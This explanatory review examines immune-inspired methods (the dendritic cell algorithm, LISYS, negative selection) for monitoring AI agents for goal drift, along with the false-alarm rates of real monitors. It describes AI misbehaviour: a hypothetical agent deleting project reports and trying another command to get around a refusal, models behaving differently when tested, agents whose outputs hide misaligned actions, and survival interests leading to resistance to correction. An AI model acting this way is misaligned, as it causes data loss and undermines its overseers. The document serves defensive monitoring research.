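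Greensmith and Aickelin therefore introduced a second score, K, which is the average k total over all of a suspect's copies. (Their printed formula leaves out multiplying each total by the number of copies, but their threshold makes sense only if that step is included.) The scanner's K is (80 + 50 + 10 − 10)/4 = 32.5. The browser's is (−140 + 80 − 60 + 30 − 10)/8 = −12.5. The threshold is the average k per step times the average number of steps a cell lasts. In this example the five k values add up to 0, so the threshold is 0 and K separates the two programs correctly.

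Their threshold for the MCAV is less sensible. They divide the total danger signal by the total safe signal, which here gives 200/100 = 2. No suspect's MCAV can exceed 1, so the rule would never raise an alarm in a recording where the total danger signal is larger than the total safe signal.

### Tests on port scans and robots

Greensmith and Aickelin compared the two versions on a small recording of a real port scan. The recording contained about 25,000 copies of suspects and 38 readings of each signal. The danger signal was the rate of outgoing packets, and the safe signal was high when that rate was steady.

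| Process | What it did | MCAV, original | MCAV, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| nmap | Carried out the scan | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| pts | Ran the terminal that started the scan | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| bash | Ran the user's command shell | 0.711 | 0.623 |
| sshd | Handled the remote login | 0.070 | 0.202 |

With the MCAV threshold set to 0.69 for this recording, the deterministic version classified all four processes correctly, while the original would also have flagged bash. Four processes are too few to establish a false positive rate. The threshold also came from the recording's own signals, which an operator watching a live system would not have in advance.

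The algorithm is fast. In earlier work, the original version classified 13 million copies in under 100 seconds. But the algorithm is sensitive to timing, and the scanner's scores changed markedly when the researchers shifted the signals to arrive up to 20 seconds before the matching activity. A cell cannot use signals from before it started sampling, so it can miss the connection if the evidence of trouble arrives before the activity.

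Greensmith and colleagues tested the original version against a self-organising map, a type of neural network that arranges examples on a grid so that similar ones lie close together. They trained the map on ten sessions of normal computer use, of about an hour each. The map classed a new set of signals as anomalous if the set was far from the nearest point on the grid. The dendritic cell algorithm had no training phase. Both methods used the same seven signals from two recordings of nearly two hours each. Each recording included a scan of 254 network addresses, and in one a user was also browsing the web with Firefox.

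The researchers divided the output into segments and scored each program within each segment. In the main statistical comparison, the dendritic cell algorithm gave the scanner significantly higher scores than the map did (p = 0.0001). The difference for Firefox (p = 0.02) was not significant under their strict cut-off of 0.01. They concluded that the algorithm was as good as an established technique and better at detecting the scan.

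The scores from the first of the largest segments that both methods used are less one-sided.

| Recording and program | Dendritic cell algorithm | Self-organising map |
|---|---|---|
| Scan without browsing: scanner | 0.12 | 0.293 |
| Scan with browsing: scanner | 0.16 | 0.078 |
| Scan with browsing: Firefox | 0.05 | 0.028 |

In the recording with browsing, both methods scored the scanner about three times as high as Firefox. In the recording without browsing, the map scored the scanner higher than the other method did. The paper reports no detection or false positive rate for either method, so its conclusion depends on which one scored the scanner higher at one segment size.

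Both methods also gave Firefox high scores while the scan was running. With the smallest segments, the dendritic cell algorithm marked nearly everything active during the scan as anomalous. Segments a hundred times larger fixed this, but then even the scanner's score rose above the halfway mark of 0.5 only briefly. When a harmless program and a harmful one are active at the same time, the algorithm has little information to distinguish them.

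The two methods also started with different information. The researchers chose and scaled the signals after observing a computer during scans and normal use, and they gave the most informative signals a heavy weight. The map used the same signals but weighted them equally, which the researchers suggest may explain part of the difference. The dendritic cell algorithm needed no record of self because experts had supplied knowledge of the attack, so its results are a poor guide to how danger-based detection would perform against something nobody had seen before.

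In *The Suitability of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Robotic Security Applications*, Oates (2010) put the algorithm on a mobile robot that had to notice an out-of-place object. He devised a way to calculate the migration threshold instead of finding it by trial and error. With the calculated value of 54, false alarms made up 4.8% of readings and misses 10.1%. The false alarm figure was less than half that of the best trial-and-error threshold, but the miss figure was barely better than random guessing. When he made the cells' thresholds more alike, false alarms at 54 rose to 15.0%, compared with 5.0% at the nearby value of 60. The results fluctuated a lot, and Oates judged his method inferior to trial and error.

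### A set of linear classifiers

Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009), in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, showed that the algorithm's signal processing is a collection of linear classifiers, which are among the simplest methods in machine learning. In the deterministic version, a cell's total is positive exactly when its summed danger signals exceed twice its summed safe signals. On a graph of danger against safety, a straight line separates the two classifications.

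All the cells use the same weights, so their boundaries are parallel, and even a hundred cells with different lifespans cannot combine to form a boundary that bends. Stibor and colleagues concluded that the algorithm was of very limited use for more complex problems.

A server that makes backups at night should send a lot of data then and little during the day. Heavy traffic is suspicious by day, and light traffic is suspicious at night because the backup may have failed. No fixed weighted sum of traffic and time of day can separate these two cases from the two normal ones. An expert could solve the problem by defining the danger signal as the difference between the actual traffic and the amount expected at that hour, but the expert would then be doing the difficult part of the detection by hand.

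Oates, who co-wrote the criticism, agreed in his thesis that standard machine learning would probably outperform the algorithm as it stood, but he wanted to modify it rather than abandon it. Each cell adds up signals over a period before it outputs a classification, so brief random fluctuations tend to cancel out. He suggested keeping this filtering and adding a training phase and a classifier that could learn curved boundaries.

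*Quiet in Class* (Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the filtering was worth keeping. Two of the algorithm's inventors, Greensmith and Aickelin, worked on the study. The researchers generated 100 artificial datasets in which a system switched between long normal and anomalous periods, with noise that made individual readings hard to classify. They compared the dendritic cell algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns the best straight boundary from labelled examples. They also tried smoothing the SVM's output over time, using either fixed-length windows or windows that ended once enough signal had accumulated, as in the dendritic cell algorithm.

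From worst to best, the results were:

1. the SVM alone
2. the dendritic cell algorithm
3. the SVM with variable windows
4. the SVM with fixed windows

All the differences were statistically significant. Smoothing over time helped, which explains how the dendritic cell algorithm could beat a trained classifier, but its own smoothing method did worse than the simplest alternative. Gu and colleagues concluded that the algorithm had more fundamental problems than its straight boundaries, and that replacing each part with something better might leave nothing of the original. Their artificial data had long steady periods, which suited fixed windows, so the ranking might differ for brief anomalies.

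The experiment left out the algorithm's most distinctive feature, the link between signals and suspect programs. The SVM was used to detect whether the system was in an anomalous state, but not to identify the program responsible. Gu and colleagues named this link and the use of many timescales at once as the next features to investigate.

Another criticism was that the algorithm had no formal definition, so different people could implement it differently. *Theoretical formulation and analysis of the deterministic dendritic cell algorithm* (2013) provided a definition and an analysis of its running time. This work makes the algorithm easier to study, but not more accurate.

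### Who decides what counts as danger

Greensmith and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the algorithm removes the need to define self but still requires someone to sort the signals into categories beforehand. If an expert mistakes a danger signal for a safe one, the algorithm will classify the source of the danger as harmless with confidence. In one of the recordings used with the port-scan detector, a safe signal barely responded to the scan, even though the researchers had tested candidate signals in advance.

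Oates mentions later work that tried to automate this step by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to generate the signals from the available measurements. The lifespans still needed manual tuning. A measurement that varies a lot may also have nothing to do with danger, so variation alone cannot determine which category it belongs in.

Gu and colleagues assigned the signals in their experiment by calculating how strongly each measurement correlated with the correct labels. This method is reasonable but needs labelled anomalies, which negative selection was intended not to require. Anyone choosing danger signals for an AI agent will likewise need either examples of the harm in question or an expert who can predict what it will look like.

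## Immune-inspired designs for monitoring AI agents

Several groups have proposed immune systems for AI agents since 2025. The most ambitious proposals are designs with no experimental results. The systems that researchers have built and tested solve narrower problems, and most target outside attacks rather than goal drift.

### Principles borrowed from immunology

In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Ben Reis and William La Cava start from a split in alignment research between behavioural methods, which examine a model's inputs and outputs, and representational methods, which examine its activations. Most projects use only one of the two, and each can miss problems. A model that recognises a test can pass a behavioural check by behaving well until the test is over. Representational methods mostly find concepts that researchers already know to look for.

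Reis and La Cava want developers to combine the two, and they draw twelve design principles from immunology and computer security. The table shows six of them.

| Principle | Immune system | Computer security | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity and redundancy | Many antibodies and several cell types | Several detection methods | Several alignment methods working together |
| Anomaly detection | Distinguishing self from nonself | Spotting unusual activity | Flagging unusual behaviour and activations |
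| Negative selection | Deletion of T cells in the thymus, and suppression of overactive responses elsewhere | Fewer false positives | Restraining oversensitive detectors |
| Zero trust | Constant monitoring of the whole body | Verifying every user and action | Testing that continues after deployment |
| Resilience and repair | Repair after an immune response | Recovery plans | A plan for responding to misalignment |
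| Strategic diversity | Independent systems that check self against nonself | Independent audits | Different methods for aligning a model and for checking it |

Strategic diversity bears most directly on drift. Reis and La Cava illustrate it with a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light in a room full of insects. Most of the insects run under the sofas, and the cleaner catches the rest. A health inspector who relies on the same light then finds nothing. Similarly, if a developer trains a model until a certain monitor stops raising alarms, the absence of alarms is no longer good evidence that the model behaves well.

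Reis and La Cava ran no experiments. They cite three studies that combined behavioural and representational methods. In one of these, an audit, a team discovered a model's hidden objective by inspecting its internal features and writing the opening words of its answers. These studies support combining methods, but they don't depend on the comparison with immunology. Reis and La Cava also expect a combined system to need more computing power and raise more false alarms. Ten independent monitors that each flag 2% of normal sessions would together flag about 18%.

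### Restraining oversensitive detectors

Reis and La Cava use "negative selection" differently from Forrest and colleagues, whose 1994 program discarded faulty detectors before they ran. Reis and La Cava would turn down whole detection methods that produce too many false positives, so that the people who maintain a model don't start ignoring alarms. This is closer to what regulatory T cells do than to what the thymus does.

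Their paper does not explain how to tell whether a detector is oversensitive. Somebody has to investigate a sample of its alarms rather than just count them, because a detector that flags many sessions may be the only one responding to a real change.

Shen and colleagues offer a procedure for testing defences before use. Their Agent-Native Immune System is a design for building six layers of defences into the agent itself.

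| Layer | Biological counterpart | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| L0: hardware trust root | DNA integrity and repair | Prove the agent's identity and show that nobody has replaced its code |
| L1: barrier | Skin | Isolate risky operations before the model reasons about them |
| L2: innate | Macrophages and other general-purpose defenders | Apply fixed rules, known attack signatures and behavioural baselines |
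| L3: adaptive | T cells and B cells | Create new defences, called vaccines, against unfamiliar threats |
| L4: ecological | Surveillance between cells | Audit messages and trust between agents |
| L5: collective | Memory cells and vaccination | Share vaccines with other agents |

A vaccine can be a rule, such as a limit on which tools the agent may call, or a small change to the model's activations or weights. A component called the Thymus Simulator tests each candidate vaccine on a collection of benign agent behaviours and calculates its Autoimmunity Rate:

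AIR = (benign behaviours blocked) / (all benign behaviours tested)

The simulator accepts a vaccine only if this rate is below a limit, typically between 1% and 5%, and the agent's reasoning remains about as consistent with its goal as before. This is the 1994 censoring step with a small error rate allowed. The collection of benign behaviours has to be large, because a vaccine that blocks none of 100 could still have a true rate of about 3%.

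The collection also grows as the agent works. If the agent drifts and nobody notices, its new behaviour enters the collection as benign. Once that behaviour makes up more than a few per cent of the collection, the simulator rejects any vaccine that would stop it.

Shen and colleagues call their paper a conceptual framework and report no measured Autoimmunity Rate. Their equations for how an infection spreads through a group of agents also need work, because agents whose protection wears off disappear from the population instead of becoming vulnerable again.

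### Who defines self for an agent

Shen and colleagues propose three scores for an agent's health:

- **Cognitive consistency** is the share of the agent's reasoning steps that fit its declared goal.
- **Behavioural legitimacy** is the share of its tool calls that were authorised, with sensitive calls counting more.
- **Ecological order** is 1 − σ/μ, where μ is the average health score in a group of agents and σ is the standard deviation.

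If an agent makes 99 authorised calls, each with a weight of 1, and one unauthorised deletion with a weight of 10, its legitimacy score is 99/109, or 0.91. Without the weights it would be 0.99, so the weighting makes a single serious violation easier to see.

Legitimacy does not measure whether the agent still has its goal. The agent in the simulated investment fund was authorised to trade, so its legitimacy score would have been a perfect 1 even while it was buying an oil company. Only its consistency score could have fallen, and the paper does not explain how to judge whether a reasoning step fits the goal. The order score has a more basic flaw, because if every agent in a group drifts by the same amount, σ is 0 and the group scores a perfect 1.

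These scores assume that people have declared a goal and granted permissions. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) in Japan disputes that human standards can serve this purpose for much longer. Its Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter runs a project called the AI Immune System, and ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* makes two claims:

1. People are too slow to oversee AI. Errors could spread through 50 systems in tens of seconds, while people might take ten minutes to notice.
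2. People cannot supply a reliable standard from outside. Models keep reaching the top scores on tests, they may have memorised the questions, and they can behave differently when they recognise a test. The chapter also relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people can never fully explain, predict or control a sufficiently complex AI system.

The project would have AI systems monitor one another and enforce standards that emerge from interaction among AI systems and people. According to the chapter, these standards should be stable because all members of an AI society would want social order and their own survival. The chapter also proposes work to reduce the risk that people would find the standards unacceptable.

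The chapter's evidence supports the claim about speed much better than the claim about standards. When every model does well on a knowledge test, the test has become too easy, but people can still decide that an agent should not delete their files. Models that behave differently when they are being tested make a human standard harder to enforce, but an emergent standard would have the same problem, because agents could behave differently when other agents were watching.

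Goal drift would also have no fixed meaning under emergent standards. If a group of agents gradually adopted new norms, the drifted behaviour would count as self, and an agent that kept to its original instructions would look abnormal. An agent's interest in its own survival is also a poor basis for a safety standard, because it can lead the agent to resist correction.

### What researchers have tested

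The ALIGN design has four layers of AI monitors, from sensors close to individual agents up to a global network. The chapter's overview, *AI Immune System (AIS)*, gives a threat response time of 15 to 30 seconds for the layers, but this is a target for a system that does not yet exist. Humans would make the decisions in 2026 and 2027, and the system would run almost autonomously between 2032 and 2035.

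The project's first test was a public competition in April and May 2026, with $3,000 in prizes. In its announcement, *AI Immune System* (2026), the chapter asked participants to build models that find harmful statements in conversations between AI agents. Bitgrit, the company that hosted the competition, supplied training conversations labelled as harmful or harmless. This is ordinary supervised classification, in which people decide what counts as harmful. Even a perfect entry would show only that a classifier can recognise the kinds of harm in its examples, not that agents can monitor one another.

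*AgentAntibody* (2026) provides better evidence for an immune-inspired design. Its system defends agents against prompt injection, in which outside text plants instructions for the agent, and keeps a lasting memory of past attacks, as the immune system does of infections. In tests on three benchmarks with four underlying models, attacks succeeded less often as the system gained experience. But this memory is less useful against drift that starts without an attacker.

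*Immuno-VLM* (2026) applies negative selection to models that process both images and text. Random detectors work poorly in high-dimensional spaces, so the method uses a language model to write descriptions of unusual things related to each normal category. It then discards descriptions that are just another name for the category or are too remote from it.

This method is a promising answer to the scaling problem because it places detectors near the edge of self, where drift is likely to occur. A developer could similarly generate near-misses of an agent's normal actions, such as emptying the folder next to the right one. But the detectors would cover only the kinds of drift that the language model suggested, so the method loses some of the generality that made random detectors attractive.

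Some systems not named after the immune system come closer to monitoring an agent's normal behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) identifies stable units of work in records of an agent's activity and checks whether new activity satisfies their conditions. In tests on clinic triage and procurement requests, it was better than general-purpose language models at finding runs that broke the expected structure or meaning.

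*LumiMAS* (2025) adds a second check to anomaly detection. A fast detector screens the logs of a team of agents, and a language model examines only the logs that the detector flags. The language model's explanations were more accurate for deliberate manipulation, such as prompt injection, than for bias and hallucination, which involve no attacker. Goal drift often involves no attacker either, so it may be among the harder cases to explain.

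### Candidate danger signals

An alternative is to look for signs of trouble, as danger theory suggests. An agent's logs and the people around it could supply several.

| Signal | What it may mean | When it appears | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed permission check | The agent is trying to exceed its authority | Before any harm, if the check blocks the action | Someone set the permissions incorrectly |
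| Loop or repeated retries | The agent is stuck and wasting money | While the problem is going on | A service is slow |
| Irreversible action, such as a payment or deletion | A mistake would be permanent | At the moment of the action | The task requires it |
| Complaint from an affected person | Somebody has noticed harm | Afterwards, sometimes by weeks | The person dislikes a correct decision |
| Unusual tool use | The agent is doing something new | At the moment of the action | The agent has a new assignment |

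Unusual tool use is evidence of nonself rather than danger. An irreversible action is not itself damage, but it makes a mistake more serious. A monitor could therefore use irreversibility to strengthen the other signals, as the dendritic cell algorithm does with inflammation.

The dendritic cell algorithm also uses safe signals. For an agent, these could include a recent backup, a program that still passes its tests, or a user's approval of the action. The agent's own report that all went well should not count as a safe signal, because in the memory experiments by Das and colleagues, the agent's visible output often did not reveal a misaligned action.

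Google's Agent Anomaly Detection already looks for several of these signs. It was in private preview in September 2026, and customers have to request access and switch it on for each agent. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* explains that the service reads logs and traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. These include prompts, responses, reasoning and tool calls. It looks for five kinds of problem:

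- tool misuse, including dangerous combinations of tools
- abuse of identity or privileges
- cascading failures, such as endless loops and repeated retries
- rogue agents, which abandon their role or depart from their instructions
- excessive use of computing power, network capacity or text processing

The "rogue agents" category is closest to goal drift. Loops and excessive use are danger signals because they cause trouble whether or not the agent has behaved that way before.

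Google's agent security service first scans all activity with fast statistical detectors. A language model then studies the sessions they flag, and a further step examines individual tool calls. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This may cause no errors and break no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual and could mean that someone is copying the company's data.

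The first step of Google's service resembles a self/nonself detector, though Google does not present the service as an immune system. The service's language model reads the same session that triggered the first alarm, so it does not supply independent evidence as co-stimulation would. It also never examines sessions that look statistically ordinary. If the first step flagged 60% of drifted sessions and the language model confirmed 90% of those, the service would detect only 54% of drifted sessions. Google's documentation does not include actual detection or false positive rates.

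A companion product, Agent Threat Detection, looks for known malicious activity, such as connections to network addresses with a bad record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. It corresponds to Janeway's inherited receptors for molecules that bacteria make. Pogorelec reports that Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past activity. If that activity was normal, customers could find false alarms before using a detector, much as the thymus tests T cells on self.

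### An agent that deletes files

Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a shared disk. In six months of records, the agent has deleted only its own temporary files, but this time it also classifies old project reports as clutter.

| Time | What happens | Self/nonself monitor | Danger monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent deletes temporary files | No alarm | No alarm |
| 10:02 | It starts deleting project reports, 200 a minute | Alarm: it has never deleted files in this folder | No alarm |
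| 10:05 | The system refuses to let it delete finance records, and it tries another command | Alarm: this folder is new too | Alarm: a refusal, then an attempt to get around it |
| 10:30 | A billing program fails because it needs the missing reports | Alarm: the deletions are still unfamiliar | Alarm: a program has stopped working |

The self/nonself monitor flags the problem first, but it would raise the same alarm if the user had asked the agent to delete the reports. The danger monitor has evidence that something is wrong, but the billing failure alone might not be enough to identify which of the many programs using the disk was responsible.

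At 10:05 the monitors can together report that this agent is doing something new and trying to get around a refusal, which is a much better reason to stop it than either alarm alone. By then, however, the agent has already deleted about 600 reports. A rule that stopped the agent at the first alarm would save nearly all of them, but it would also interrupt every legitimate clean-up of a new folder.

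The company could instead make the response depend on which monitors raise an alarm.

| Self/nonself monitor | Danger monitor | Possible explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A new task, or drift that has not yet caused visible harm | Pause the deletions and ask the user |
| No alarm | Alarm | A fault elsewhere, or a familiar action that has become harmful | Look for the cause before blaming the agent |
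| Alarm | Alarm | Drift, an attack or a serious error | Suspend the agent and restore the files |
| No alarm | No alarm | Normal work, or drift that neither monitor can detect | Let the agent continue |

Two alarms still don't establish drift, since the agent might have misread the name of a folder.

The company should not copy Matzinger's rule that a T cell dies if it recognises its target without co-stimulation. A monitor built that way would discard its detector for deleted reports after it flagged a few harmless clean-ups. If an agent drifted slowly, the monitor could discard the detector for each new habit before the habit did any damage.

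### Late damage and silent drift

The longer a monitoring system takes to respond, the more files an agent can delete. Google Cloud runs its analysis separately from the agent's work so that monitoring doesn't slow the agent down. If the analysis and response took five minutes, an agent deleting 200 files a minute would remove 1,000 before anyone stopped it. Even the ALIGN project's target of 15 to 30 seconds would allow 50 to 100 deletions. The body can usually tolerate losing some cells before it responds because it grows new ones, but a company can recover deleted files only if it has a copy.

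One remedy is to make actions reversible. If the delete command moves files to a holding area for 30 days, people can still restore them after the billing program fails at 10:30. Payments and emails are harder to undo, so an agent may need to get approval for them first.

Another remedy is to check each action before it runs. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another Google preview feature, in which a second model checks each proposed tool call against the customer's rules and can block it. This solves the timing problem, but somebody has to foresee the harm and write a suitable rule. If no rule protects project reports, the deletion may go through.

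None of this helps when drift produces no danger signal. The agent in the simulated investment fund could buy an oil company without failing a permission check, looping or causing an error. A monitor that treated complaints as danger and praise as safety would have misjudged both agents, because investors complained about the faithful one and articles praised the drifting one.

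## Autoimmunity and the problem of false alarms

A company that adds monitors to catch more drift also gets more false alarms. The body faces the same trade-off because it makes T cell receptors at random, and some of them bind to its own tissue. Autoimmune disease can arise in several ways, each with a rough counterpart in a drift monitor.

### How autoimmunity arises

Autoimmunity can arise when the thymus doesn't display some of the body's own proteins to developing T cells. The AIRE gene lets thymus cells make proteins that otherwise occur only in particular organs. In people with mutations in this gene, T cells that bind those proteins survive and attack the organs. The resulting disease, autoimmune polyglandular syndrome type 1, typically damages the parathyroid and adrenal glands and can also affect the liver, skin and pancreas.

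Meyer and colleagues simulated the loss of AIRE in their model of the thymus by removing 3,361 genes, which eliminated only 15% of the different self-peptides. The T cells most likely to survive then bound peptides that were 1.6 times as abundant in the organs the disease affects as in other organs. Even with AIRE intact, the model left six tissues less well protected than the rest, including the pancreas, liver and stomach, and all six are involved in known autoimmune diseases.

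Just as the immune system can attack the body's own tissue, a drift monitor can flag a legitimate task that is missing from its reference. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured a similar effect in monitors that screen messages to a chatbot. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary messages from one public collection, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of ordinary messages from another.

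The remedy is to give the monitor a fuller description of self. Anthropic lets organisations list the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust, so that the monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, stops blocking routine internal work. This only loosely resembles AIRE, because the genome already specifies the proteins that AIRE brings into the thymus, while a company has to write its own list and usually discovers what is missing through false alarms.

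Another cause of autoimmunity is molecular mimicry, in which a foreign molecule resembles one of the body's own. Rheumatic fever can follow a streptococcal throat infection because immune cells and antibodies that recognise the bacteria also attack the heart. A monitor can make a similar mistake after a real incident. Suppose an agent deletes a company's project reports, and the company then bans agents from deleting more than 50 files a minute. The ban will also stop an agent that removes expired backups every night. The company can correct this mistake by editing the rule, whereas an immune response can continue after the bacteria are gone.

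Regulation can also fail. Babies born with a defective FOXP3 gene lack working regulatory T cells, and their immune systems often attack the gut, skin and pancreas within months. In AI monitoring, the counterpart is a failure of whatever checks an alarm before the system acts on it, such as a human reviewer or another model. This analogy is loose too, because many regulatory T cells recognise self and so act where the body's own molecules are present, while a reviewer may know no more about normal behaviour than the detector does.

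### Ten drifted sessions in a million

Suppose a monitor examines a million sessions, ten of which have drifted. It flags 99% of the drifted sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 10 true alarms (10 × 0.99) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001), so about 1% of its alarms will be true.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

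where p is the base rate of drift, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. For half the alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal, so

f = p × d / (1 − p) = 0.00001 × 0.99 / 0.99999 ≈ 0.0000099

or about 1 in 100,000.

| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
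| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly helps, because it adds only a tenth of a true alarm on average. The base rate matters far more. If 10,000 of the million sessions had drifted instead of ten, 91% of the original monitor's alarms would be true.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this reasoning to a small computer network. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of alarms would be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce this to 58%, while raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance more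 than the ability to recognise intrusions. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than his scenario required.

Nobody knows the base rate of goal drift in deployed agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions run by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session raised a highest-severity alert. Serious misalignment seems rare among these agents, but the counts leave out anything the monitor missed.

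### Safeguards in the body and in LISYS

Besides the thymus, the body has several safeguards that limit the damage from self-reactive T cells, and each has a counterpart in software.

| Safeguard | In the body | In software | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | A T cell responds only after enough of its receptors have bound | A detector raises an alarm only after several matches | A small or slow attack never reaches the threshold |
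| Co-stimulation | A T cell also needs a second signal from another cell | A person or another program has to confirm the alarm | The source of the second signal makes mistakes too |
| Inactivation | A T cell that binds its target without the second signal dies or stops responding (anergy) | The system deletes or suspends an unconfirmed detector | A correct detector disappears because nobody confirmed it |
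| Regulatory T cells | They suppress other immune cells | A second check can overrule an alarm | It overrules a correct alarm |

Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, built the first three into LISYS, Hofmeyr's intrusion detector that describes each network connection as a 49-bit string. Its detectors go through these stages:

1. LISYS creates a random detector and compares it with live traffic for four days, the tolerisation period. If the detector matches anything, LISYS replaces it.
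2. A surviving detector needs ten matches to raise an alarm. Its count falls by about one a day, so occasional matches rarely add up.
3. A human operator then has a day to confirm the alarm. If the operator does nothing, LISYS deletes the detector.
4. A confirmed detector can become a memory detector, which stays in use indefinitely and raises an alarm after a single match. LISYS replaces the others after two weeks on average.

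LISYS trains on live traffic, so it doesn't need a clean self set collected first, but it relies on attacks being rare while a detector matures. If an intruder were active throughout that period, LISYS would come to treat the intruder's traffic as self.

Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 50 days of traffic on a network of 50 computers, leaving out web and file servers because they constantly communicate with new computers and have no stable pattern of normal connections. They tested LISYS on 30 days of simulated normal traffic with the same mix of connections, followed by recordings of seven real incidents. LISYS detected all seven and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day, or about one for every 14,000 connections.

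The safeguards accounted for much of this. Raising the activation threshold from one match to ten cut false alarms almost tenfold, and human confirmation cut them by a factor of three. Shortening the tolerisation period from four days to half a day increased them from 1.7 to 15 a day. In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman later tested a simplified version on a smaller network and also found that false alarms fell as the tolerisation period grew, in their case roughly linearly.

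Hofmeyr and Forrest drew each normal connection in the original test at random, so normal behaviour never changed and unusual but harmless connections did not arrive in bursts. An activation threshold works best under those conditions, so the test was easier than real use in this respect.

### Testing each part of LISYS

In *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) tested LISYS on 62 days of traffic in its original order, with five attacks inserted. They raised the activation threshold to 100 matches and the tolerisation period to 20 days. They compared LISYS with a simple detector that stored every distinct connection from the first 30 days and flagged any others after that.

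| Detector | Attack packets caught | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Exact list of normal connections | 97.7% | 101.7 |
| The same list, with approximate matching and human confirmation | 80% to 98% | About 20 |
| Full LISYS | 61.4% | 4.1 |

On this network, 4.1 false alarms a day is about one for every 1,500 connections, roughly nine times the rate in the original test. LISYS usually flagged at least one packet from each of four attacks, but it caught the fifth in only 1 of 120 runs. That attack had 12 packets, so it had little chance of producing 100 matches.

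Glickman and colleagues also removed parts of LISYS to see which ones mattered:

- **Memory detectors** made no significant difference. The attacks came a day apart, so ordinary detectors still had high match counts from the previous attack.
- **Different encodings on different computers**, which should reduce holes, did not significantly change average performance. They did make the number of false alarms more consistent from run to run.
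- **Replacing old detectors** helped. When the researchers also froze the detectors after 30 days, LISYS caught fewer attack packets, and it raised more false alarms than a version with the same tolerisation period that kept replacing them.

The reduced LISYS and the stored list with all its improvements performed almost equally well. LISYS kept a small but statistically significant advantage, which the researchers attributed to its use of detectors for nonself instead of a list of self. Detectors may help because LISYS counts matches separately for each one, so several similar anomalies count for more than several unrelated ones.

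Most of the reduction in false alarms therefore came from approximate matching, thresholds and confirmation. A developer can add all of these to a detector that models normal behaviour directly, without using negative selection. However, the researchers tuned the settings on some of the test data, and performance varied widely between runs. The experiments were also simulations, so the confirmations presumably came from the correct labels rather than from a person with limited time.

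### Published rates for AI monitors

Developers have begun to publish false positive rates for monitors of language models and agents. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block risky actions so that the user does not have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and flags an action when in doubt. The second reasons about flagged actions and can overrule the alarm, much as regulatory T cells suppress immune responses.

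Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The dangerous actions were cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way, so they resemble goal drift more closely than most test data do. The miss rates are rough because there were only 52 dangerous actions.

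*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes another Anthropic monitor, which stops models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a guard model, which screens users' messages and a model's answers for unsafe content.

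| Monitor | Unit | Share flagged | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons monitor | Exchange with a user | 0.05% | 500 |
| Auto mode, both stages | Agent action | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Guard model | Harmless answer | 2.32% to 2.80% | 23,200 to 28,000 |
| Guard model | Harmless user message | 3.69% to 5.05% | 36,900 to 50,500 |

The weapons monitor's figure covers all traffic, so some of its flags may be correct. Even so, the figure is 50 times the false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 at which half of all alarms would be true in the example of a million sessions. All these monitors target particular harms that their developers could describe in advance. A detector that learned only from normal behaviour would probably raise more false alarms, because it would also flag behaviour that is new but harmless.

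The false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. If the auto mode classifier checks 100 actions in each session and wrongly blocks 0.4% of normal actions at random, about a third of normal sessions will contain at least one wrong block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a block, whether right or wrong.

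### When a second signal helps

Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms dramatically. Suppose each of two monitors flags 0.32% of normal sessions. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same normal session in 0.32% × 0.32% of cases, which is about 1 in 100,000. But the correct formula for any two monitors is

P(both flag a normal session) = P(A flags it) × P(B flags it, given that A did)

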